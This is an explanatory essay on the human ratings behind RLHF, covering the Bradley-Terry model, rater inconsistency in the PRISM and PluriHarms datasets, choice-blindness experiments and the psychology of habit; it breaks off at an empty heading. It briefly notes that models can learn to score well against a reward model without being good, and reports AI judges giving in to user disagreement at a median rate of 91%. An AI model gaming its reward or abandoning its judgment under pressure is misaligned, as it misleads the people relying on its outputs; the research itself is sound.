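# Habit, anchoring, conformity and social practice in the human ratings used to train AI

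## From ratings to a reward model: what is assumed about raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, mostly large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. A rater (many papers write "annotator") reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A developer fits a reward model to many such judgments, or labels. The reward model gives any answer a single score, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The method is useful because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful one.

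The mathematics that turns labels into scores treats each label as a noisy reading of a stable utility. This is a fixed ranking of outputs that the rater holds before being asked and reports regardless of the wording, the order of items or who else is present. Routine, the previous item, colleagues' opinions and the rules of the job can also affect a judgment. How much they matter for AI training depends on which of them the mathematics can treat as noise and which end up in the scores as if they were quality.

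### The three steps of RLHF

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual order of work in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A developer first takes a language model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on good answers written by people, which gives it a reasonable starting style.

Raters then compare answers. One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model said Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Raters are often asked to do more than choose an answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes scales of five or eight points that run from a strong preference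 for one answer to a strong preference for the other, although developers commonly reduce the result to a binary label before training. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the other, so both may be wrong.

The developer then fits the reward model to these labels. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

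In the final step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise the average score minus a penalty, with weight λ, for drifting from the starting model. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained hard against it can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the labels. Its derivation relies on the same formula for raters' choices, so any error in that formula affects this method too.

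### Where human ratings are still used in 2026

Human comparison is no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so the developer can reward correct results directly. Liu and colleagues regard such checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because they do not directly capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style. For those qualities, developers also use AI judges, language models that pick the better of two answers at much lower cost than a person. But these judges stand in for human judgment, and many systems keep some human supervision to hold them close to it.

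Outsiders know little about the mix of human and non-human preference data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" and mentions feedback that users give through thumbs buttons, but it doesn't name any preference datasets or give the share that comes from humans. The Claude Opus 4.8 system card, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, refers to workers on data platforms who help improve the models through "preference selection". According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent public releases of such data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

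The evidence about raters is seriously limited because researchers outside the leading laboratories have to work with public datasets and participants they recruit themselves. They cannot check whether effects of the same size occur in the labels used to train the leading models.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula that links scores to choices dates from 1952 and takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. Then

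P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the modelled rater picks the output with the higher score. Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1 and β is 1. The exponent is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that the rater picks A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. With β at 3, the same gap in scores gives a probability of about 0.95. With β at 0, the probability is 0.5 whatever the scores.

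Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by searching for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If 73 raters in 100 chose A, the best-fitting gap (with β at 1) is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Only gaps matter, because adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. β also cannot be separated from the scale of the scores using the labels alone, since doubling β and halving every score gives the same probabilities. The basic version therefore drops β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for every rater. Some variants give each rater a separate β to allow for differences in care or expertise.

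*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the Bradley-Terry formula as the binary logit, a standard model of consumer choice. The formula makes the testable prediction that odds multiply along a chain, so if raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they should prefer A to C about 84% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles among the known violations, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. A model that gives each option a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle.

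Few users of the model would defend it as an account of human psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls it "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and denies that it implies human values are literally scalar or logistic. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't establish what the fitted scores measure. To establish that, developers need further assumptions about the raters.

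### Four assumptions about raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find an implicit theory of measurement in RLHF: people have preferences about outputs, the rating task captures them, and combining the labels recovers the signal when raters disagree. Each of these assumptions can fail even if the others hold.

- The rater has a preference between the two outputs. A rater with no view at all usually has to click on something, and the label looks like any other.
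- The preference is stable, so that the rater would give the same answer tomorrow, or after fifty other items. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, points out that preferences can shift while a rater labels many examples in a row, although the training treats those examples as independent.
- The question captures the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. All three could be perfectly consistent and still be answering different questions.
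- Errors are independent across raters. One person's mistake on an item should not make it more likely that the next person errs in the same direction.

A reward model can accurately predict what raters click even when any of these assumptions is false, but it would then be a mistake to read its scores as a measure of what raters want. The assumptions can also hold to different degrees. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many rating tasks plausibly meet them, particularly where one answer is clearly better, as in the question about the South African president. They expect the assumptions to hold less well for value-laden or ambiguous judgments, where people may construct a preference while answering.

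### Why inconsistent answers refute nothing by themselves

The Bradley-Terry model allows for a rater who prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday. It is a random-utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random component that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) recount in *Time Will Tell* that economists added the random component because people often choose differently when they face the same options again. The component can stand for misperception, passing changes of taste, or differences between people. If a hundred raters each compare A and B once and 73 choose A, we can't tell from those labels whether all hundred waver or 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B.

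People can have stable preferences even when their answers seem inconsistent. Since the 1970s, experimenters have asked people both to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble and to put a value on each. The safer gamble tends to do better when people choose than when they assign values, and many researchers concluded that people have no stable preference to measure. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which results could arise if each person had stable preferences, preferences varied between people, and each way of asking had its own noise. Even under their strictest assumptions, half of all possible combinations of results could arise this way. Of the 747 experiments they re-examined, about 70 to 80% showed the mismatch between choices and values, but 80 to 90% were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

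Part of the same paper's data links each person's choices to that person's own valuations. Using those links, and assuming that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, the researchers rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings of the data. They caution that any such rejection might be a rejection of the added assumptions instead. For research on raters, several linked answers from the same person are much more useful than overall percentages.

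A clear majority of choices for A also does not prove that A has the higher utility. Suppose a rater feels that A is better by one unit 60% of the time and that B is better by two units the other 40%. The rater usually picks A, although B is better by 0.2 units on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that we cannot infer preferences from choices alone without some assumption about the shape of the noise. They propose using response times as a remedy. People decide faster when the difference feels large, so if the rater chooses B slowly, those choices cannot come from strong feelings in favour of B.

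Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility reading up to a point. They are willing to call it a weak preference, and to train on it, when a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. But they object that the model cannot distinguish this rater from one who has no preference, or from one whose answers follow the wording or the order of presentation. An experiment can distinguish them by changing something irrelevant to quality and checking whether the answers move in a predictable direction.

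### Independent noise and shared bias

Direction matters because developers combine labels. Suppose one of two outputs really is better, each rater identifies it with probability 0.6, and the raters err independently. A single rater is then not much use, but the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. The principle goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem, which assumes that voters are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

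Now suppose that some feature of the item misleads everybody a little, so that each rater is right with probability 0.45. This is a shared bias, an error that pushes many raters the same way. The majority of 101 raters is then right only about 16% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that percentage further.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right with probability 0.6 | Majority right if each is right with probability 0.45 |
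|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The raters in the last column need not talk to each other or copy anyone, as long as the same thing misleads them all. The length of an answer could plausibly do this. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest that raters who are tired or who struggle to evaluate the content may fall back on the rule that longer is better. They do not measure whether this happens.

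The rationality parameter, β, cannot correct for a bias that leads most raters to choose the worse output. As long as β is positive, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring output more than half the time. Lowering β brings that share closer to one half but never below it. When 55% of labels favour the worse output, the best fit therefore gives it the higher score, and training pushes the AI system towards it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that some earlier methods fit a single β to account for systematic bias. Making that β negative would reverse the comparisons in which raters were misled, along with all the sound ones.

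Four influences on raters could produce errors of this kind: habit, anchoring, conformity and social practice. A habit is a response that a familiar situation still triggers after its original purpose has gone, such as favouring a layout that an earlier project required. Anchoring shifts a rater's judgment towards a value or answer seen beforehand, such as a label the software has already filled in. Conformity means moving one's answer towards what others answered or are expected to answer. A social practice is a shared, rule-governed way of doing a job that determines what counts as a correct answer, so a rater who follows the guidelines faithfully may not be reporting any personal preference.

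## Preferences that are formed on the spot or absent

Habit, anchoring, conformity and social practice can influence a label most when the rater has no firm view. Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have studied the answers people give without firm views. Researchers have recently begun to look for such answers in people's ratings of AI systems.

### Stable, constructed and absent preferences

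Suppose three raters score an answer in which an AI system declines to say whether a famous musician is a good role model. The first has long believed that AI systems should stay out of such questions, and would approve of the answer next week too, whatever the wording. This rater has a stable utility. The second has never considered the matter and scores the answer highly after noticing that it is balanced, but on another day might notice that it is evasive. This rater has a constructed preference, which is formed while answering from whatever the question draws attention to. The third has no opinion on the question but has to put the slider somewhere, and the resulting score is called a non-attitude.

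All three raters could produce the same label. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose sorting labels by how much they reveal about the rater's values. Developers would train on genuine preferences, exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, and use constructed preferences with caution while improving the question. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers answers that come from misreading the task or the scale. Developers would address these by fixing the task or screening the raters.

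The main way to tell these cases apart is to ask the rater again. If the rater's score for the same item varies when the question is repeated, the rater may have no attitude toward it. If the score changes only when the wording changes, the rater probably formed the preference on the spot. The distinction is not sharp, and the researchers make it partly by content. A reply to "Hello" gives raters little to prefer, while a rater can reasonably see a refusal to discuss a celebrity as either good or bad.

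Asking raters the same question again cannot reveal that they read a word such as "helpful" differently, because each may apply their own reading consistently. To find such differences, researchers have to compare how groups of raters respond across many items, or interview raters about how they understood the criterion. If two raters want different things from an AI system, a developer might offer each a different system, but if they only read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

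### Evidence from surveys and gambles

The classic evidence of non-attitudes comes from American election research. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a study that asked the same people the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side on successive occasions, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

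People's party loyalties were much more stable over time than their opinions on any policy. School desegregation was one of the most stable policy issues, and the least stable was the role of government and private business in areas such as housing and utilities. Converse thought that many people had never considered that last issue before the interviewer raised it, and so made "rather capricious constructions". He also estimated that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would keep to the same side after two years, although he inferred this from voting records rather than repeat interviews.

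If thirteen in twenty people choose the same side both times, there is more than one possible explanation. Many of them may have non-attitudes: if 30% of people held firm views and the other 70% tossed a coin each time, half of the coin-tossers would repeat their answer by luck. People may instead have real but wavering preferences, as the random-utility model describes, with each person taking their usual side about 77% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65). Converse's comparison between topics is more informative than the overall figure, because it links unstable answers to questions that are remote from people's lives.

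Constructed preferences show up most clearly when the same person answers in two formats, as in the experiments with gambles described earlier. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people who chose the bet that was likelier to win often set a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. Their explanation was that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust down too little, whereas the prize does not dominate a direct choice.

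Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview in which a male student chose between two bets and also bid for each one. Bet A had 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B had 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. On average the two are worth almost the same, about 385 and 386 points. The student chose B over A all three times, but he bid more for A each time, offering 500, 650 and 550 points for A and always 400 for B.

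His answers were steady within each format, so repeating only the choice would have shown a stable preference for B, and repeating only the bidding would have shown one for A. People who rate AI answers could likewise rank two answers one way when comparing them directly and the other way when scoring each on its own. Consistency on repeated items is therefore necessary for a stable utility but not sufficient.

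One student's answers are weak evidence about people in general, but because they are repeated and linked, they are harder to attribute to noise than the group percentages that O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues re-examined.

Paul Slovic's article *The Construction of Preference* (1995) is the best-known statement of this idea. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people build a preference from the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than reporting a complete ranking they already hold. The idea was already current when the article appeared. *Decision under Conflict*, a technical report for 1989, named "the constructive nature of judgment and choice" as the major theme of its research. On this view, a constructed preference still carries information because it shows which considerations a person found important in one setting, but it is less certain that the same considerations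 would matter most in another.

### Two datasets of AI ratings

Most datasets of AI ratings cannot be used to check whether raters are consistent, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two public datasets with enough overlap to attempt this check.

The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which people wrote their own opening prompts and rated up to four models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the raters. In later turns, they scored two answers at a time, both from the model whose opening answer they had rated highest.

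The second dataset contains judgments of prompts rather than answers. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle illustrated the bottom of the scale, and a request for help trafficking children illustrated the top. The researchers chose many borderline prompts, on which they expected people to disagree.

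In both datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in raters' own scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs that one person rated | 683 | 673 |
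| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The paper's conclusion from the last row, that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater, is doubtful for PRISM. The 56.4% appears to come from a much larger pool than the 683 pairs, because an appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold and finds 54.9% of them inconsistent. The researchers matched items by the similarity of their prompts. Each opening prompt in PRISM drew up to four answers, which make six pairs, so its 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If those pairs make up most of the pool, many of the supposed inconsistencies are just raters preferring one answer to another, as the task required.

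The smaller pool has a milder version of the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have been responding to a difference between the answers.

### Identical answers with different scores

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average gap of 35. They read and classified each one.

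| Classification | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello", with scores of 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, with scores of 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, with scores of 47 and 1 |
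| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a user's view of people who lead insurrections, with scores of 63 and 85 |

These percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are. All 44 cases were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, and the paper does not report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how many of the consistent answers were non-attitudes or constructed preferences.

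Kirk and colleagues had earlier looked at identical answers without selecting the inconsistent ones. They also found 44 cases, a different set, in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, usually because two versions of a model gave the same reply. The median gap between a person's scores was 1 point and the average was 5.8, compared with an average of 35.4 when different people scored the same answer. But nearly all of these duplicates appeared in the same turn, so the small gaps mostly show how precisely people can place a slider, not whether they would give the same score a week later.

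It is also unclear how much time separated the scores in the other set. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings from different occasions, but some of the prompts come from the middle of a conversation, such as one thanking the model for its "very helpful advice". At that stage PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, so some of the duplicates were probably side by side. A rater who gave one of them 100 and the other 50 had not changed their mind over time. They might have been careless, or picked a winner because the task seemed to call for one.

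The classification depends on the researchers' judgment. They counted large gaps as non-attitudes mainly where they thought no one could plausibly have a preference about the item. They put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in that category, along with 7 of 8 factual questions. They treat this close match between content and category as support for the taxonomy, but the content had already helped to determine the category. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

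The cases do show that labels of this kind exist and can look like strong preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest treating one answer as better than another if it scores at least 5 to 10 points higher. By that standard, a 50-point gap between two identical greetings would enter the training data as a clear preference for one of them.

### Similar requests in different words

PluriHarms tested whether rewording a request changes how harmful it seems. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail.

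| Pair judged equivalent | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In one extreme case, a rater gave 100 to the first reactor prompt and 0 to the second. More than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points between the app prompts, but in both directions, so the average hardly moved. Averaging over raters would remove most of that error. On the reactor prompts, scores tended to shift in the same direction, by 15 points on average. If the two requests are equivalent, the wording introduced a shared bias.

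It is debatable whether the two prompts are equivalent. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reasonable person could find the first more obviously reckless. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper says independent validation would strengthen confidence in those decisions.

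The overall figure of 35.7% counts 240 pairs of ratings as inconsistent, but these appear to include 106 that the researchers class as consistent in their closer analysis. In those 106 observations, all from the four unequal pairs, raters scored the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful over 15 points higher. The overall count appears to include them because it uses only the size of the gap. In the closer analysis, 78 observations (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. Of these, 47 had gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent prompts, and in the other 31 the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

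The researchers also ran a small survey in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to equivalent prompts.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They argue that removing careless or unsettled answers has a substantial effect in one direction. If those answers only added random noise, removing them should have little effect on a large group's average.

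They could not measure inconsistency here with repeated items, because PluriHarms has none. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same rater's scores for a random set of prompts of the same size

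A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their answers did have some structure. The more consistent half, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

This ratio may not measure inconsistency. PluriHarms prompts range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Suppose two raters score the same five prompts, ordered from least to most harmful. One gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, a variance of 20. The other gives 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100, a variance of 820. If random sets of either rater's scores have an expected variance of 900, the first rater's ratio is about 0.02 and the second's is about 0.91. The second rater therefore looks nearly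 random, despite distinguishing more finely between the prompts and giving no contradictory scores.

The same example suggests why consistency and severity go together. A strict rater soon reaches the top of the scale and has little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own variance only partly corrects for this, since the scores bunch together most in the serious themes. Random clicking could also contribute, because someone who clicks anywhere on the scale will average about 50, have a ratio near 1, and look lenient if attentive raters average more than 50. That would be a data problem and would not mean that people with unstable views are more permissive about harm.

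The published figure of 18.6% seems to add two results together. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Those add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but removing the inconsistent raters changed only the first 17, about 11% of verdicts.

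Some verdicts would change whichever raters were left out, because the dataset has many borderline prompts and each panel has only five members. A comparison with randomly chosen halves of the raters would show how many, but the paper doesn't report one. A changed verdict also doesn't show which group was right. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

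### Inattention and richer noise models

Inattention would explain much of this more simply. A tired or hurried rater could easily give "Hello" a 10 and later a 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict a rater's inconsistency ratio, and that the ratio varies more between themes than between raters. A few bad raters are therefore unlikely to be responsible.

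The reply does not rule out lapses of attention on particular items. People who read carefully when the subject is abortion may stop reading when it is a greeting, and that would also make inconsistency depend on content. Whether a rater was inattentive or had no preference may not matter much for training in this case, since the score for the greeting doesn't reflect the rater's values either way. It matters more for the choice of remedy, because better pay or a slower pace might restore attention but would not give raters opinions they don't have.

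Defenders of current methods can also argue that statisticians already have models with separate noise levels for each rater and each item, which could absorb whatever pattern the inconsistencies have. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but object, persuasively, that a single scale of noise, however detailed, merges labels that should be handled differently. A label with no information should be discarded, while one that holds only under a certain wording can still be useful if the developer knows the wording. They also argue that ordinary noise models cope badly with errors that lean towards leniency, but this argument depends on the correlation with harm scores, which has the weaknesses described above.

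The evidence supports a more modest claim than the one in *Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that annotation responses "often do not" reflect genuine preferences. The paper's abstract in the conference listing is milder, saying that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination", which is hard to dispute. Measuring how often the assumption fails would require a dataset that repeats items by design.

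### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Another kind of experiment tests whether raters recognise their own choices. In the original studies of choice blindness, people picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026) adapted the method to AI ratings in *Aligning to Illusions*.

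Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After choosing the better answer, participants sometimes saw a second page that showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and no longer showed the other answer.

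Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four. AI models then sorted the written reasons by the answer they fitted, with manual checks:

- 18 said that the displayed answer was not the one chosen.
- 69 gave reasons that fitted the answer originally chosen.
- 42 gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer.
- 71 were too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it".

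In one of the 42 cases, a participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu takes the results as evidence that raters construct their preferences, but participants could have had a good reason for their first choice and still not objected to a swap. To object, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen, realise that the page showed the other one, and be willing to say that the website was wrong. The 69 reasons that fitted the original answer suggest that many participants remembered something about why they had chosen it. Nine people who reported none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so not everyone who stayed silent was unaware of it.

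The paired answers may also have been close in quality. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A swap between two similarly good answers is easy to miss and would not matter much to the person who misses it.

The experiment also does not show that 91% of labels, or any other percentage, are wrong. The participant's choice was recorded before the swap, and ordinary rating work involves no swaps. Wu separately tested reward models with deliberately corrupted labels to see what effect such errors would have if they occurred.

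In about a fifth of the swapped cases in the experiment, people gave specific reasons for preferring an answer they had just rejected. A developer who asks raters to justify their labels therefore cannot assume that a plausible justification shows what led the rater to choose the label.

A follow-up could test the stronger claim by showing participants the same pair again later. If they returned to their first choice, the swap would mainly have exposed poor memory. If they chose the answer that had been presented as theirs, the preference must have been easy to replace. Wu cites earlier research in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and lists the stability of repeated choices as a question for future work.

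### The same test on AI judges

Developers who distrust human raters might turn to AI judges, so Wu ran a version of the experiment on fifteen language models from eight providers. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The experimenter then told the model it had chosen the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. These rates are much lower than the human one, but the models had an easier task because their earlier answers were still in the conversation, whereas the human participants had no record to check. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasons, four accepted the false attribution significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Wu concludes that some models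 had been comparing the claim with their earlier explanation. Six others did not need the explanation, since they still rejected nearly every false claim without it.

Open disagreement had a far larger effect than false attribution. In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and told the model to reconsider. The thirteen models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91%.

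As with the human participants, all of this happened after the first judgment. An automated pipeline that stops at the judge's first answer would not expose the judge to either kind of pressure. The results matter more where a judge discusses its verdict with a user or with other models. The fifteen models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and they differ so widely that it is risky to guess how a newer judge would do without testing it.

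## Habit in raters' judgments

Asking a rater the same question twice can expose a preference made up on the spot, but it will usually miss a habit, because habits make choices more repeatable. A rater who always picks the answer with bullet points will probably do so again next week, and will seem to have a stable preference. To detect a habit, researchers have to change the purpose of the rater's choice and check whether the choice changes too.

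### What psychologists count as a habit

Psychologists use the word "habit" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it means anything a person does often. In their review *Psychology of Habit*, Wood and Rünger (2016) name two defining features. A recurring cue in the situation triggers the response, and the response does not adjust to short-term changes in what the person wants or what the response achieves. Habits are also usually fast and need little thought, but the same is true of many other responses.

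The standard test for habit, called the outcome-devaluation test, comes from experiments on rats by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues in the 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with nausea, and returns the rat to the lever. No pellets arrive during this stage, so the rat can't learn anything new about pressing. Rats with moderate training press less once they no longer want the food, but rats with extensive training keep pressing, and researchers then call the behaviour a habit.

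Wood and Rünger describe a study that applied the same idea to people. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. When people with the same strong habit watched music videos in a campus meeting room, they ate little of the stale popcorn. The habit depended on the setting, so a rater might similarly favour bullet points out of habit on one rating platform and judge more freely on another.

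Habits can also affect how much people read. In a study of travel choices, people who habitually cycled or drove looked at less information, considered fewer alternatives and searched mostly for facts about their usual option. When the experimenters drew participants' attention to the decision process, they chose other options more often, but they returned to their usual choice as the decisions continued. If raters behave similarly, a reminder to read both answers carefully may help only for a while.

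### Taste, shortcuts, fatigue and expertise

Suppose a rater spent months on a project whose guidelines asked for bullet points, and has now moved to one whose guidelines say that layout doesn't count. The rater understands the new rule and means to follow it, but keeps picking the bulleted answer out of habit. Similar labels can also have other causes.

| Cause of the labels | Example | What would distinguish it from a habit |
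|---|---|---|
| Stable taste | A rater finds lists easier to read and picks them when asked for a personal preference. | The rater can set the taste aside when asked to judge accuracy alone. |
| Deliberate shortcut | A hurried rater picks the longer answer because longer answers are usually more complete. | The rater drops the rule on learning that the longer answers are padded. |
| Fatigue | After four hours, a rater stops reading and clicks on the first answer. | The pattern grows during a shift and disappears after a break. |
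| Expertise | A pharmacist rejects an answer at a glance because it recommends a dangerous dose. | The pharmacist accepts the same dose in a short story about a poisoning. |

These causes can combine. A shortcut that a rater repeats for months may turn into a habit. A tired rater may also fall back on a habit that they override when fresh. Wood and Rünger report that people rely on habits when stress or distraction makes it harder to pursue a goal deliberately.

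Asking raters for their reasons is unlikely to show whether they chose an answer out of habit or preference. According to the same review, people tend to infer from how often they do something that they intended to do it. A rater who has picked bulleted answers for months may sincerely say they like them, even if they now pick them out of habit.

### How readily people form habits

Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people through repetition alone. In the original demonstration (Tricomi and colleagues, 2009), 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate their fill of one of them. Those who trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who trained for one day.

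De Wit and colleagues failed in five experiments to show that longer training produces stronger habits. Two of these were attempts to repeat the snack experiment. In one of the other three, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks. The group with more practice was no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

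Later results conflict. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and then made it less likely. People with three days of extra practice cut back on pressing just as much as people with less practice. But *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that habits formed within a few hundred repetitions, in under an hour. Its participants had to unlearn a practised response, and longer practice led to more slips back to it.

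Researchers can also find habits where none exist. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that the snack experiments did not reliably make the snack worthless, partly because experimenters cannot force people to eat until they are full and partly because participants may misunderstand the aim of the task. Someone who still wants the snack a little, or who thinks the experimenter wants them to continue, has a reason other than habit to keep pressing.

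The laboratory record is a reason to be sceptical of any claim that a few minutes of practice created a habit. It casts little doubt on habits that people build over years, such as eating popcorn at the cinema. Raters who make thousands of comparisons in the same interface could plausibly develop habits too.

### People who believed they were training an AI

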